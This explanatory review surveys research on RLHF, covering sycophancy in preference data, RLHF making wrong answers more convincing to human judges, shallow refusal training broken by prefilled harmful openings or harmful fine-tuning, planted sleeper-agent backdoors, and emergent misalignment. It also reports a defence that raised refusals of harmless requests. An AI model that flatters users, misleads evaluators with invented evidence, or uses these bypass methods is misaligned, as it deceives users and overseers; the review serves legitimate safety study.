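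Agreeing with a user isn't always sycophantic, because the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by having a language model mark whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The paper applies this method to three sets of human votes: Anthropic's data, which Sharma and colleagues had used; Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts; and Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries to study diverse values. The gap in the table is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

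| Votes | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data and 52% in Community Alignment. Many of these choices were right because the user's claim was valid. These figures don't support the idea that people simply prefer flattery. The exception is Chatbot Arena's votes on invalid moral claims, where the preference for agreement was strongest.

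Even when judges vote soundly, a reward model may learn to reward agreement itself. This can happen if users are usually right, so that responses agreeing with them usually win, and the model can't tell valid claims from invalid ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend checking the mix of valid and invalid claims in the data before training and reweighting it where necessary.

### How biased votes change the policy

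*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, examines how votes affect a model's behaviour. The formulas below use this report's β, which is the inverse of the paper's. A small β means a weak KL penalty and strong optimisation.

Take a prompt that contains a false claim, and suppose that every possible answer either endorses the claim (A = 1) or corrects it (A = 0). Votes between two endorsing answers, or between two correcting ones, can't tell the reward model which kind is better. Only mixed pairs can. Let P be the chance that judges prefer the endorsing answer in a mixed pair. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the judges and the reward model fits them perfectly, then

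average reward for endorsing − average reward for correcting = average of log(P / (1 − P)).

If judges choose the endorsing answer 62% of the time in every mixed pair, the reward gap is 0.5. An imperfect reward model still gives endorsing answers a higher average reward as long as the judges' bias is large enough compared with the model's errors.

The average on the right isn't the same as the win rate. Suppose endorsing answers win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the other tenth, where the flattery is blatant. They then win 54% of votes overall, yet their average reward is 0.09 lower than that of the other answers, because the few pairs on which judges are nearly unanimous outweigh many weak preferences the other way.

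The next step is from the reward to the policy. Under the ideal policy derived earlier, each answer's probability is multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. Shapira and colleagues show that

change in the rate of endorsement = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance and Z is the average of e^(r/β), both under the starting model. The covariance is positive if endorsing answers have a higher average weight e^(r/β) than correcting ones. In that case optimisation makes the model more sycophantic, and otherwise it doesn't.

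The formula becomes simpler if every endorsing answer scores g points more than every correcting one. If the starting model endorses the claim with probability p, the trained policy endorses it with probability

p × e^(g/β) / (p × e^(g/β) + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 30% and g is 0.5. With β = 1, the new rate is 0.3 × 1.65 / (0.3 × 1.65 + 0.7), or 41%. With β = 0.25, it is 0.3 × 7.39 / (0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7), or 76%. The table also shows a weaker bias, in which judges choose the endorsing answer 56% of the time, which corresponds to the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature.

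| β | Endorsement if judges favour it 56% of the time | Endorsement if judges favour it 62% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before RLHF | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 35% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 54% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 76% |

A slight bias in the votes can therefore cause a large change in behaviour if the penalty is weak. The size of the change also depends on the starting model. When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately p(1 − p)g/β, which is small if the model nearly always corrects the claim. But strong optimisation can still make a rare fault much more common. With g = 0.5 and β = 0.25, an endorsement rate of 1% rises to 7%.

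Strong optimisation can have the opposite effect from weak optimisation, so average rewards aren't enough to predict what it will do. Suppose every endorsing answer scores 1, while nine in ten correcting answers score 0 and the tenth, an especially good explanation, scores 5. Endorsing answers have the higher average reward, so under weak optimisation (β = 5) the policy's endorsement rate rises from 30% to 31%. Under stronger optimisation (β = 1), the policy gives most of its probability to the excellent corrections, and the rate falls to 7%. The reverse can also happen if a few endorsing answers are exceptionally persuasive.

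Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models score agreement with the user above accuracy. They used prompts from Sharma and colleagues in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 accurate ones, then scored them with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the size of the reward model made little difference.

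On the remaining 60% to 70% of prompts, the average reward was higher for accuracy. The researchers tested whether these averages predicted the effect of optimisation, using best-of-n sampling on a different model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the average reward was higher for agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

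This is decent evidence for the mechanism, but weaker evidence for the figure of 30% to 40%. The instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their accuracy, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. Reward models might simply give higher scores to an encouraging tone. Large developers also use bigger reward models, trained on data that outsiders can't test.

### Penalising agreement

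One remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false claim. Let M₁ be the average of e^(r/β) for endorsing answers and M₀ the average for correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is

λ = β × log(M₁ / M₀), or zero if M₁ is no larger than M₀.

In the example with a constant reward gap of 0.5, λ is also 0.5, so the penalty cancels the gap exactly and the endorsement rate stays at 30%. Of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the penalised one is the closest to the ordinary RLHF policy, as measured by KL divergence.

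The penalty doesn't make the model less sycophantic than it was before RLHF. It also requires detecting, during training, when a user's claim is false and an answer endorses it. This is difficult when the claim is only implied or the endorsement is mild, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Setting a separate λ for each prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers suggest a single one for all prompts with false claims. They haven't tested this penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal under best-of-n sampling.

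Another approach is to have someone other than the prompt's writer judge the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the same person does both, because people who hold a misconception tend to prefer answers that share it. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment on invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

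Replacing human judges with an AI judge does not necessarily remove bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. For each value, they wrote one set of grading instructions that emphasised it and one that suppressed it. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a small Llama model trained on the emphasised versions agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on the suppressed versions. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The 2.95-point difference is small, and the researchers chose the values expecting this kind of effect, but it shows that grading instructions can introduce a bias that did not come from human judges.

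### How much sycophancy comes from preference training

The mechanism could be real without being the main source of sycophancy. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and that some kinds of sycophancy increased during training. When they used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. They point out that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy would have trained it out, but Claude 2 was still sycophantic after training.

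Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, and another how often it sides with the user's stated opinions, where 50% is neutral. A third counts personal-advice answers that validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a questionable premise. The table gives each score after supervised fine-tuning and then after preference training.

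| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abandons a correct answer | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Sycophantic in personal advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of about 0.3 points. The largest rise after supervised fine-tuning came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses no human preferences and raised OLMo 3's score on opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%.

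These results are strong evidence that a model can be very sycophantic before preference training. They don't fully rule out human preferences as a cause, because other models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the supervised data. In all three families, the preferred answers in the training pairs were also more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity. The models were trained with DPO or a similar method, so the study doesn't measure what happens when reinforcement learning optimizes heavily against a separate reward model.

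The word "sycophancy" also covers behaviours with different origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. They measured how firmly a model held its answer separately from how far a suggestion moved it:

lead = log P(model's answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it.

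The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as its original lead. Suppose it gives its own answer a probability of 80%. Its lead is 2.1 if the suggested answer starts at 10%, and 4.4 if the suggested answer starts at 1%. A push of 3 would usually change the model's answer in the first case but not the second. A trained model may therefore switch less often than its base model just because it is more confident, even if it gives the user's claim the same weight.

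Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to claims in the prompt, and that a professor's claim moves them more than an unreliable person's. Post-training changed the size of these effects but not the ranking of the sources. When the user objected during a conversation without offering a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version dropped them more often. If the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up confident answers about as readily as uncertain ones. This looks more like compliance than a response to evidence. But the post-trained versions include models with only supervised fine-tuning, so preference training isn't necessary for this behavior.

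Yang and colleagues got a different result for base models, which abandoned correct answers 59% to 78% of the time, more often than the same models did after supervised fine-tuning. They escalated their challenges from a simple rebuttal to one with a citation, and had the models answer in their own words instead of choosing a lettered option. The type of pressure seems to matter enough that we can't tell from a single sycophancy score which training stage is responsible.

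Most of this evidence suggests that RLHF is insufficient. It often leaves sycophancy at roughly the same level as supervised fine-tuning did, and human judges' votes do little to reward reducing it. Sycophancy can also increase after training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

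### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

A flattering answer works because the judge or user already leans towards it, while a persuasive one can convince even a judge who has no stake in the answer and is trying to get it right. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing such judges without making it more accurate.

In the question-answering task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model of the same size wrote solutions to coding problems. The researchers could measure correctness in both tasks because careful readers without a time limit had established the right answers to the passage questions, and the coding problems had an average of 34 tests each.

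The judges for the passages were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the whole passage but had only three minutes, and most people need closer to fifteen to read 5,000 tokens. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

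The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards, one from a reward model trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other from a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This reward imitated the judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its correlation with a judge's verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two judges.

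RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three settings, but the judges approved more answers. The table's false approval rate is how often judges accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Setting | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
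| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. Error rates rose for 71% of the judges in that setting, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people don't explain the results. The judges also kept trying. They used the full three minutes on passages from both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

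Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, for instance by starting in favor of one option and ending in favor of the other. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One judge accepted a wrong answer because of a statistic the model had made up. The programs it wrote also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so judges relied more on their own tests. In one case, a program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The model's program for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3%, and the judge easily found its error.

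Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for actually being correct. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less. So the larger rise in false approvals was due to the original rewards, not to reinforcement learning alone.

### Why the result is in doubt

The rewards had a more basic fault than the judges' weaknesses. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, were building on the experiment when they found that their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to the code, which cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it found that the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question in 86% to 88% of examples.

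The reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the passage, so they couldn't check whether the argument was true. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, sounding convincing was almost the only way to raise the reward.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, this time giving both models the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%, no better than chance.

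They also ran the new setup with the information missing again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on the passage. But reward hacking, which they defined as the reward rising while accuracy fell, disappeared even without the passage. This conflicts with the claim in their summary that the missing information was entirely responsible for reward hacking. The change of model or the added reasoning must have contributed, but they didn't test those separately. Their definition is also narrower than the original finding, in which approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same.

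The re-examination covers only one of the three settings in full. Chandna and colleagues had little computing power and didn't retrain the model that used the task-specific reward, although its reward model also lacked the passage. In programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. These faults are less severe, so they cast less doubt on the programming result. Programming is also the setting least like RLHF, because its reward came from two tests instead of a model of human judgements.

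The re-examination included no new study with human judges. In the original experiment, the judges saw the full passages and accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. The re-examination challenges the claim that an ordinary, competently run RLHF process produced this increase, not the increase itself.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real judges can't read every long document either and judges in earlier experiments hadn't seen the whole story. This is true of much human evaluation, and it makes the experiment a useful example of the problem Lang and colleagues analysed, where the judge sees only part of what happened. But the judges in those earlier experiments had other ways to check an argument, and a person who can search a passage for three minutes is better placed to judge an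 answer than a reward model that is never given it. The reply also doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the policy, which a developer who wanted correct answers would have no reason to do.

The original paper doesn't mention the shortened passages. An appendix table omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, so readers could easily have taken the omission for shorthand. The paper presented its training as standard practice, but shortening the passages was not standard.

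Both sides agree that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people. Chandna and colleagues accept that this has happened in deployed systems that learned from their users' feedback (OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025). They distinguish this from feedback given by hired annotators, and consider the original experiment uninformative about the latter. A user may reward an answer for being pleasant, whereas an annotator has instructions and is usually judging an answer to someone else's question.

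The size of the effect in a well-run process is still unknown. With the full passage, the retrained model was wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured how often those wrong answers would fool a person. Suppose the false approval rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment with the general reward. Answers that were both wrong and approved would then fall from about 24% of the total to 20%, because the model made fewer mistakes. In that case, RLHF would have made the model more useful overall but its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

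## Tests of how deep and how lasting the trained behaviour is

The experiments on flattery and persuasion examine what behaviour RLHF teaches. Others test how well that behaviour persists when someone attacks the model or trains it further. Most count refusals of harmful requests, which are easier to measure than honesty or care. They mostly use small open models, because outsiders can inspect both the finished model and the base model it came from.

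### Comparing a trained model with its base model

Lin and colleagues checked which token an RLHF model and its base model each ranked first. A finer comparison gives the same text to a safety-trained model and its base model and uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The difference at position t is

D_t = KL(π_trained(next token | prompt, first t − 1 tokens) ‖ π_base(next token | prompt, first t − 1 tokens)).

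*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compares the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, both trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, with their base models. On harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, the chat and base models' next-token probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. The researchers call this shallow alignment, meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer.

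Simple arithmetic shows why this could be a problem:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation | harmful opening).

Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer 70% of the time and, once it has started, continues 90% of the time, so 63% of its answers are harmful. If training cuts the chance of starting to 0.1% but leaves the chance of continuing unchanged, the share of harmful answers falls to 0.09%. The model will look very safe in ordinary tests, but anyone who gets it past the opening will find that it still continues 90% of the time.

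The measurements are broadly consistent with this account. Llama 2's chat model normally gave almost no harmful answers, but the rate rose to 42.1% when its answer began with the first five tokens of a harmful one, and to 57.0% with the first 40. The base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama 2) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the requests, but only 2.1% and 1.0% when the answer began with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base models could already finish a refusal, so safety training only had to make them start one. Llama 2's chat model began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with one of two stock phrases.

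Shallow alignment is a finding about refusals, though people sometimes apply it more broadly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, notes that the evidence doesn't establish that post-training affects only style, or that safety as a whole is a filter added on top of the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that a model's internal activity separates harmful answers from harmless ones more and more clearly as the answer goes on. The signal is strong at the special markers that open the assistant's turn and much weaker in the ordinary text of the answer. So the model has information about the harm even as it continues the harmful answer, but training has not connected that information to what the model does next.

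### Why the change stays near the start

Qi and colleagues suggest that neither supervised fine-tuning nor RLHF teaches a model to stop a harmful answer once it has begun. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the examples, and nobody naturally writes an answer that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In RLHF, once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

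Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical version of this for the RLHF objective. Let h_t be the expected harm of an answer given its first t tokens. Young proves that the slope of expected harm, which training follows downhill, is

the sum over positions t of the average of Cov(h_t, ∇ log π(y_t | earlier tokens)).

The second term in the covariance is the change to the model's parameters that would make token y_t more likely. A position therefore contributes only if the choice of token there changes the expected harm. The contribution is zero after the point where the harm is settled, which Young calls the harm horizon.

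Let h_t be the expected harm of an answer given its first t tokens. The average squared change in h_t at a position measures how much that position matters, and these averages add up to the total variance of harm. Suppose a model refuses with its first token 90% of the time, and 80% of its other answers are harmful. The first token then accounts for 0.0576 of the total variance of 0.0736, or 78%, and all later positions account for the remaining 0.016. If training raises the refusal rate to 99.9%, that remainder falls to 0.00016, because the model writes a hundredth as many answers that don't begin with a refusal. It therefore learns a hundredth as much from the later positions.

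Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective and that better optimisation can't deepen it. This is true once an answer has already done its harm, but not when it has only got as far as "Sure" and can still turn into a refusal. The formula for the ideal policy also applies after such an opening. If the starting model switches to a refusal 5% of the time, and switching earns 5 points more reward, then with β = 1 the odds of switching rise by a factor of e^5 and the ideal policy switches 89% of the time. Perfect optimisation would therefore produce fairly deep alignment in this case. Real training falls short because it samples so few bad openings, as Qi and colleagues explained. Young's paper contains no experiments. Young also notes that all positions share the same parameters, so training can change later words as a side effect, though in this theory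 the change is unrelated to harm.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue in whatever direction the text has already taken. After the first words of a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest quite well, so training has little left to correct. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it, so a token at 5% gets a push of 0.95 and a token at 99% gets 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model is nearly certain of every later token, supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave the later positions almost unchanged.

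Real models predict the next token with less certainty than the theorem assumes. In the two Llama base models measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. At those later positions the push is still 0.5, about half its maximum, so this effect can explain only part of the gap between early and late positions.

If models simply continue in the current direction, as the theory holds, an attack should work in the middle of an answer as well as at the start. Shallow alignment alone does not predict this. Lyu and colleagues found that chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 could be turned to harmful answers more than 75% of the time even after they had been refusing for many words, so protecting only the start of an answer is not enough.

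Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer a third explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that early tokens get a stronger training signal because they influence everything that follows, and that this holds equally for supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO. But they analyse only the supervised loss. RLHF multiplies each token's signal by a reward for the whole answer, so it needs a separate argument, such as Young's. In their measurements on Llama 3 models, the difference from the base model is about 1.8 at the start and about 0.5 later on, which is a less extreme pattern than the phrase "the first few tokens" suggests.

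### Training that reaches further into the answer

If models rarely recover from a harmful opening because they were never trained to, training them to do so should help. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples of answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, and fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on them along with ordinary requests. The table gives the success rates of four attacks.

| Attack | Before | After |
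| --- | --- | --- |
| On the opening of the answer, mild | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| On the opening of the answer, strong | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Through the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Through the sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Deepening the training made the model only slightly less useful. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The deeper training also helped against attacks that the examples didn't cover, which is the best evidence that shallowness causes some of the weakness. It helped least against attacks through the prompt, so shallowness isn't the whole cause.

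Lyu and colleagues compared this remedy with their own, which trains the model to recover from harmful passages anywhere in the answer. They gave Llama 2's chat model three kinds of further supervised training and attacked it with harmful passages of four lengths.

| Further training | Attacks at the start | Attacks in the middle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 4–21% | 18–34% |
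| Recovery from harmful passages anywhere | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Training on more examples of ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable. Each of the two kinds of recovery training worked best against the attack it resembled, but also helped against the other. The broader training also protected against four published attacks of other kinds, and the highest success rate among them fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. These are good results, but all four attacks predate the defence, and nobody designed a new one to beat it.

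Preference training can also affect an answer beyond its first few words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a form of DPO that introduces its training data in stages and measured how strongly it suppressed each token of unsafe answers. Over the first 128 tokens, total suppression was about three times that of standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. Standard DPO therefore had some effect that far into the answer, and changing the training schedule strengthened it.

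Young proposes changing the objective itself by adding a penalty whenever the model, placed partway through a harmful answer, is unlikely to start backing out. Beyond the harm horizon, the best policy then backs out at position t with probability

σ(logit(p) + μγ^(t − 1)),

where p is the base model's probability of backing out, logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), μ is the strength of the penalty and γ is how much of it remains from one token to the next. With p = 1% and μ = 5, the probability rises to 60% at the first token. If γ is 0.98, it is only 2% by the hundredth token. Keeping γ at 1 would hold it at 60% throughout, but the policy would have to move much further from the base model, which could cost it some fluency or knowledge. Young hasn't tested this on a model. The formula also counts any token that signals an attempt to back out, such as "Sorry", whether or not the model follows through.

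*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Davis, takes the opposite approach and makes use of shallowness. The model starts each answer by briefly assessing what the user wants, then writes down a decision to comply or refuse before it replies. Reinforcement learning rewards the decision if it matches the known nature of the conversation. On attacks spread over several turns, the average share of safe answers rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B. Training only the words up to the decision was enough to change the replies.

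The defence also made both models refuse more legitimate requests. On a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, Llama's refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% and Qwen's from 7.2% to 26.4%. On a second set, both rates ended above 54%. The defence was weakest on a collection of conversations by human attackers, where 41.5% of Llama's answers and 24.8% of Qwen's were still unsafe. The method is reinforcement learning, but the reward comes from a rule rather than human judgements, so the results show what could be added to RLHF, not what RLHF does by itself.

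### What later fine-tuning does to refusals

Companies that adapt a model for their own use often fine-tune it on harmless data, without intending to change its safety. Qi and colleagues measured how this affects the rate of harmful answers, which was 1.5% for Llama 2 and 1.8% for Gemma before fine-tuning. In the columns marked "protected", the fine-tuning method limits changes to the first five tokens of an answer.

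| Later training | Llama 2 | Llama 2, protected | Gemma | Gemma, protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

A rise from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on summaries is strong evidence that the trained behaviour is fragile, because the training was unrelated to safety and was not meant to cause harm. But Gemma, which had also been through RLHF, barely changed when trained on the same data. The risk of erosion therefore varies between models, and RLHF doesn't make erosion inevitable.

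How well the trained behaviour lasts also depends on the later training. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on general instructions and answers, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 0–1.4% to 21–26%. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained one of the same models, Qwen 2.5 7B, to sort news articles by topic. The model's rate of harmful answers rose only from 7.0% to 8.0% on one benchmark and fell slightly on two others. Learning to sort news probably changes how a model answers requests less than training on general instructions does, but Bach and colleagues also trained more aggressively, which may explain part of the difference.

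Deliberate retraining does far more damage. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the rate for the news-sorting model rose from 7.0% to 95.0%. Llama 2's rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within only six training steps, and Qi and colleagues found that the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. The shortcut that helps models learn to refuse also seems to make that training easy to undo.

Their protection slows this down through a weight on each token's training signal,

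w_t = 2σ(β_t × [log π_original(y_t) − log π_new(y_t)]),

where β_t sets how strongly position t resists change and is unrelated to the KL penalty. Every weight starts at 1. Suppose the new training has made a token 2.7 times as likely as it originally was, a difference of 1 in the logarithm. With β_t = 2, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight has dropped to 0.24 and learning at that position has nearly stopped. With β_t = 0.1, which they used from the sixth token on, it is still 0.95. After retraining on harmful examples, the protected models gave harmful answers 4.6% (Llama 2) and 1.9% (Gemma) of the time, compared with 88.9% and 81.6% without protection.

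Wang and colleagues protect particular tokens instead of positions. They picked the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, including "I", "cannot", "but" and the comma. Making these tokens more likely in Qwen 2.5's base model cut its share of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for 50 random tokens had no real effect. Suppressing the original 50 raised the share only to 41.5%, so the model had other ways of answering safely.

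They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5's chat model on three tasks, with a tenth of the data harmful, and compared the two kinds of protection on one benchmark.

| Task | No protection | First five tokens | Fifty safety tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Judging the tone of film reviews | 95.0% | 45.5% | 20.5% |
| Sorting news | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% |

Protecting the first five tokens was much less effective here than in the experiments of Qi and colleagues. On mathematics it also kept the model from learning the task, with accuracy at 56%, compared with about 81% for the other two methods. Protecting 50 tokens worked better, but harmful answers were still two to four times as common as before fine-tuning, when the rate was 7.0%. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can build in both methods, but someone with their own copy of the model can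 leave them out. The methods also preserve only refusals, and none of these studies measured whether honesty or resistance to flattery lasts any better.

A developer can repair the damage. Bach and colleagues brought harmful answers back to 1% or less in all three of their models with further training aimed at the positions where the base model's preferences had survived. The repair restored the original level of safety but left the original weaknesses, since a strong attack succeeded 44.5% of the time against one repaired model, compared with 47.4% before any of the fine-tuning.

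Passing a safety test may not show that the behaviour will survive an update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that pass standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty but fail all three after a single step of training on harmless data. Nobody has shown that such a model arises by accident, but developers should still repeat their safety tests after every update, even when the training data is harmless.

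### Bad behaviour that survives safety training

Safety training also has to remove bad behaviour that a model has already learned. The best-known test of this is the 2024 Sleeper Agents study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the researchers planted harmful behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. They then applied the standard remedies of supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave. The planted behaviour could survive all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model only appeared safer.

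RLHF can miss a hidden trigger because, if the trigger never comes up during training, the bad answer never gets a low score. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in 100,000, there is a 73% chance that it never appears in a run with 31,000 prompts, the number Ouyang and colleagues used. The same gap in training coverage leaves models unable to recover from harmful openings.

The researchers planted the behaviour by choosing a rare trigger and training the model until it responded reliably. A fault that develops by itself might be weaker and more varied, and it might show up in ordinary conversations, where RLHF can correct it. The study shows that RLHF can't be relied on to remove a well-hidden fault, but it doesn't measure how often such faults arise.

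Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, partly answer the objection, because nobody designed the triggers their models acquired. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. They tested three common remedies on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All three made the models look well behaved in the usual tests, but some bad behaviour came back when a prompt resembled the bad training data.

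The first remedy is to dilute the bad data with good data. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% if the prompt asked for an answer laid out like code. Without that cue, the rates never exceeded 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. In another experiment, the harmful examples all concerned fish. When they made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave bad answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip, but to none about being bored on a road trip.

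Training on good conversations afterwards, which is closest to what a developer would do with RLHF, worked much better. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o's rate of bad answers was close to zero in the usual test and 0.41% with the coding cue. The latter is about ten bad answers in 2,400, all to two of the eight questions. The original model gave none, so a small part of the fault remained.

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to generalise from it. The instruction can then trigger misbehaviour. One set of models trained to write insecure code under an instruction to be malicious also misbehaved when told only to be direct and honest. Two unrelated inoculation prompts gave quite different results, so the size of this effect is hard to predict.

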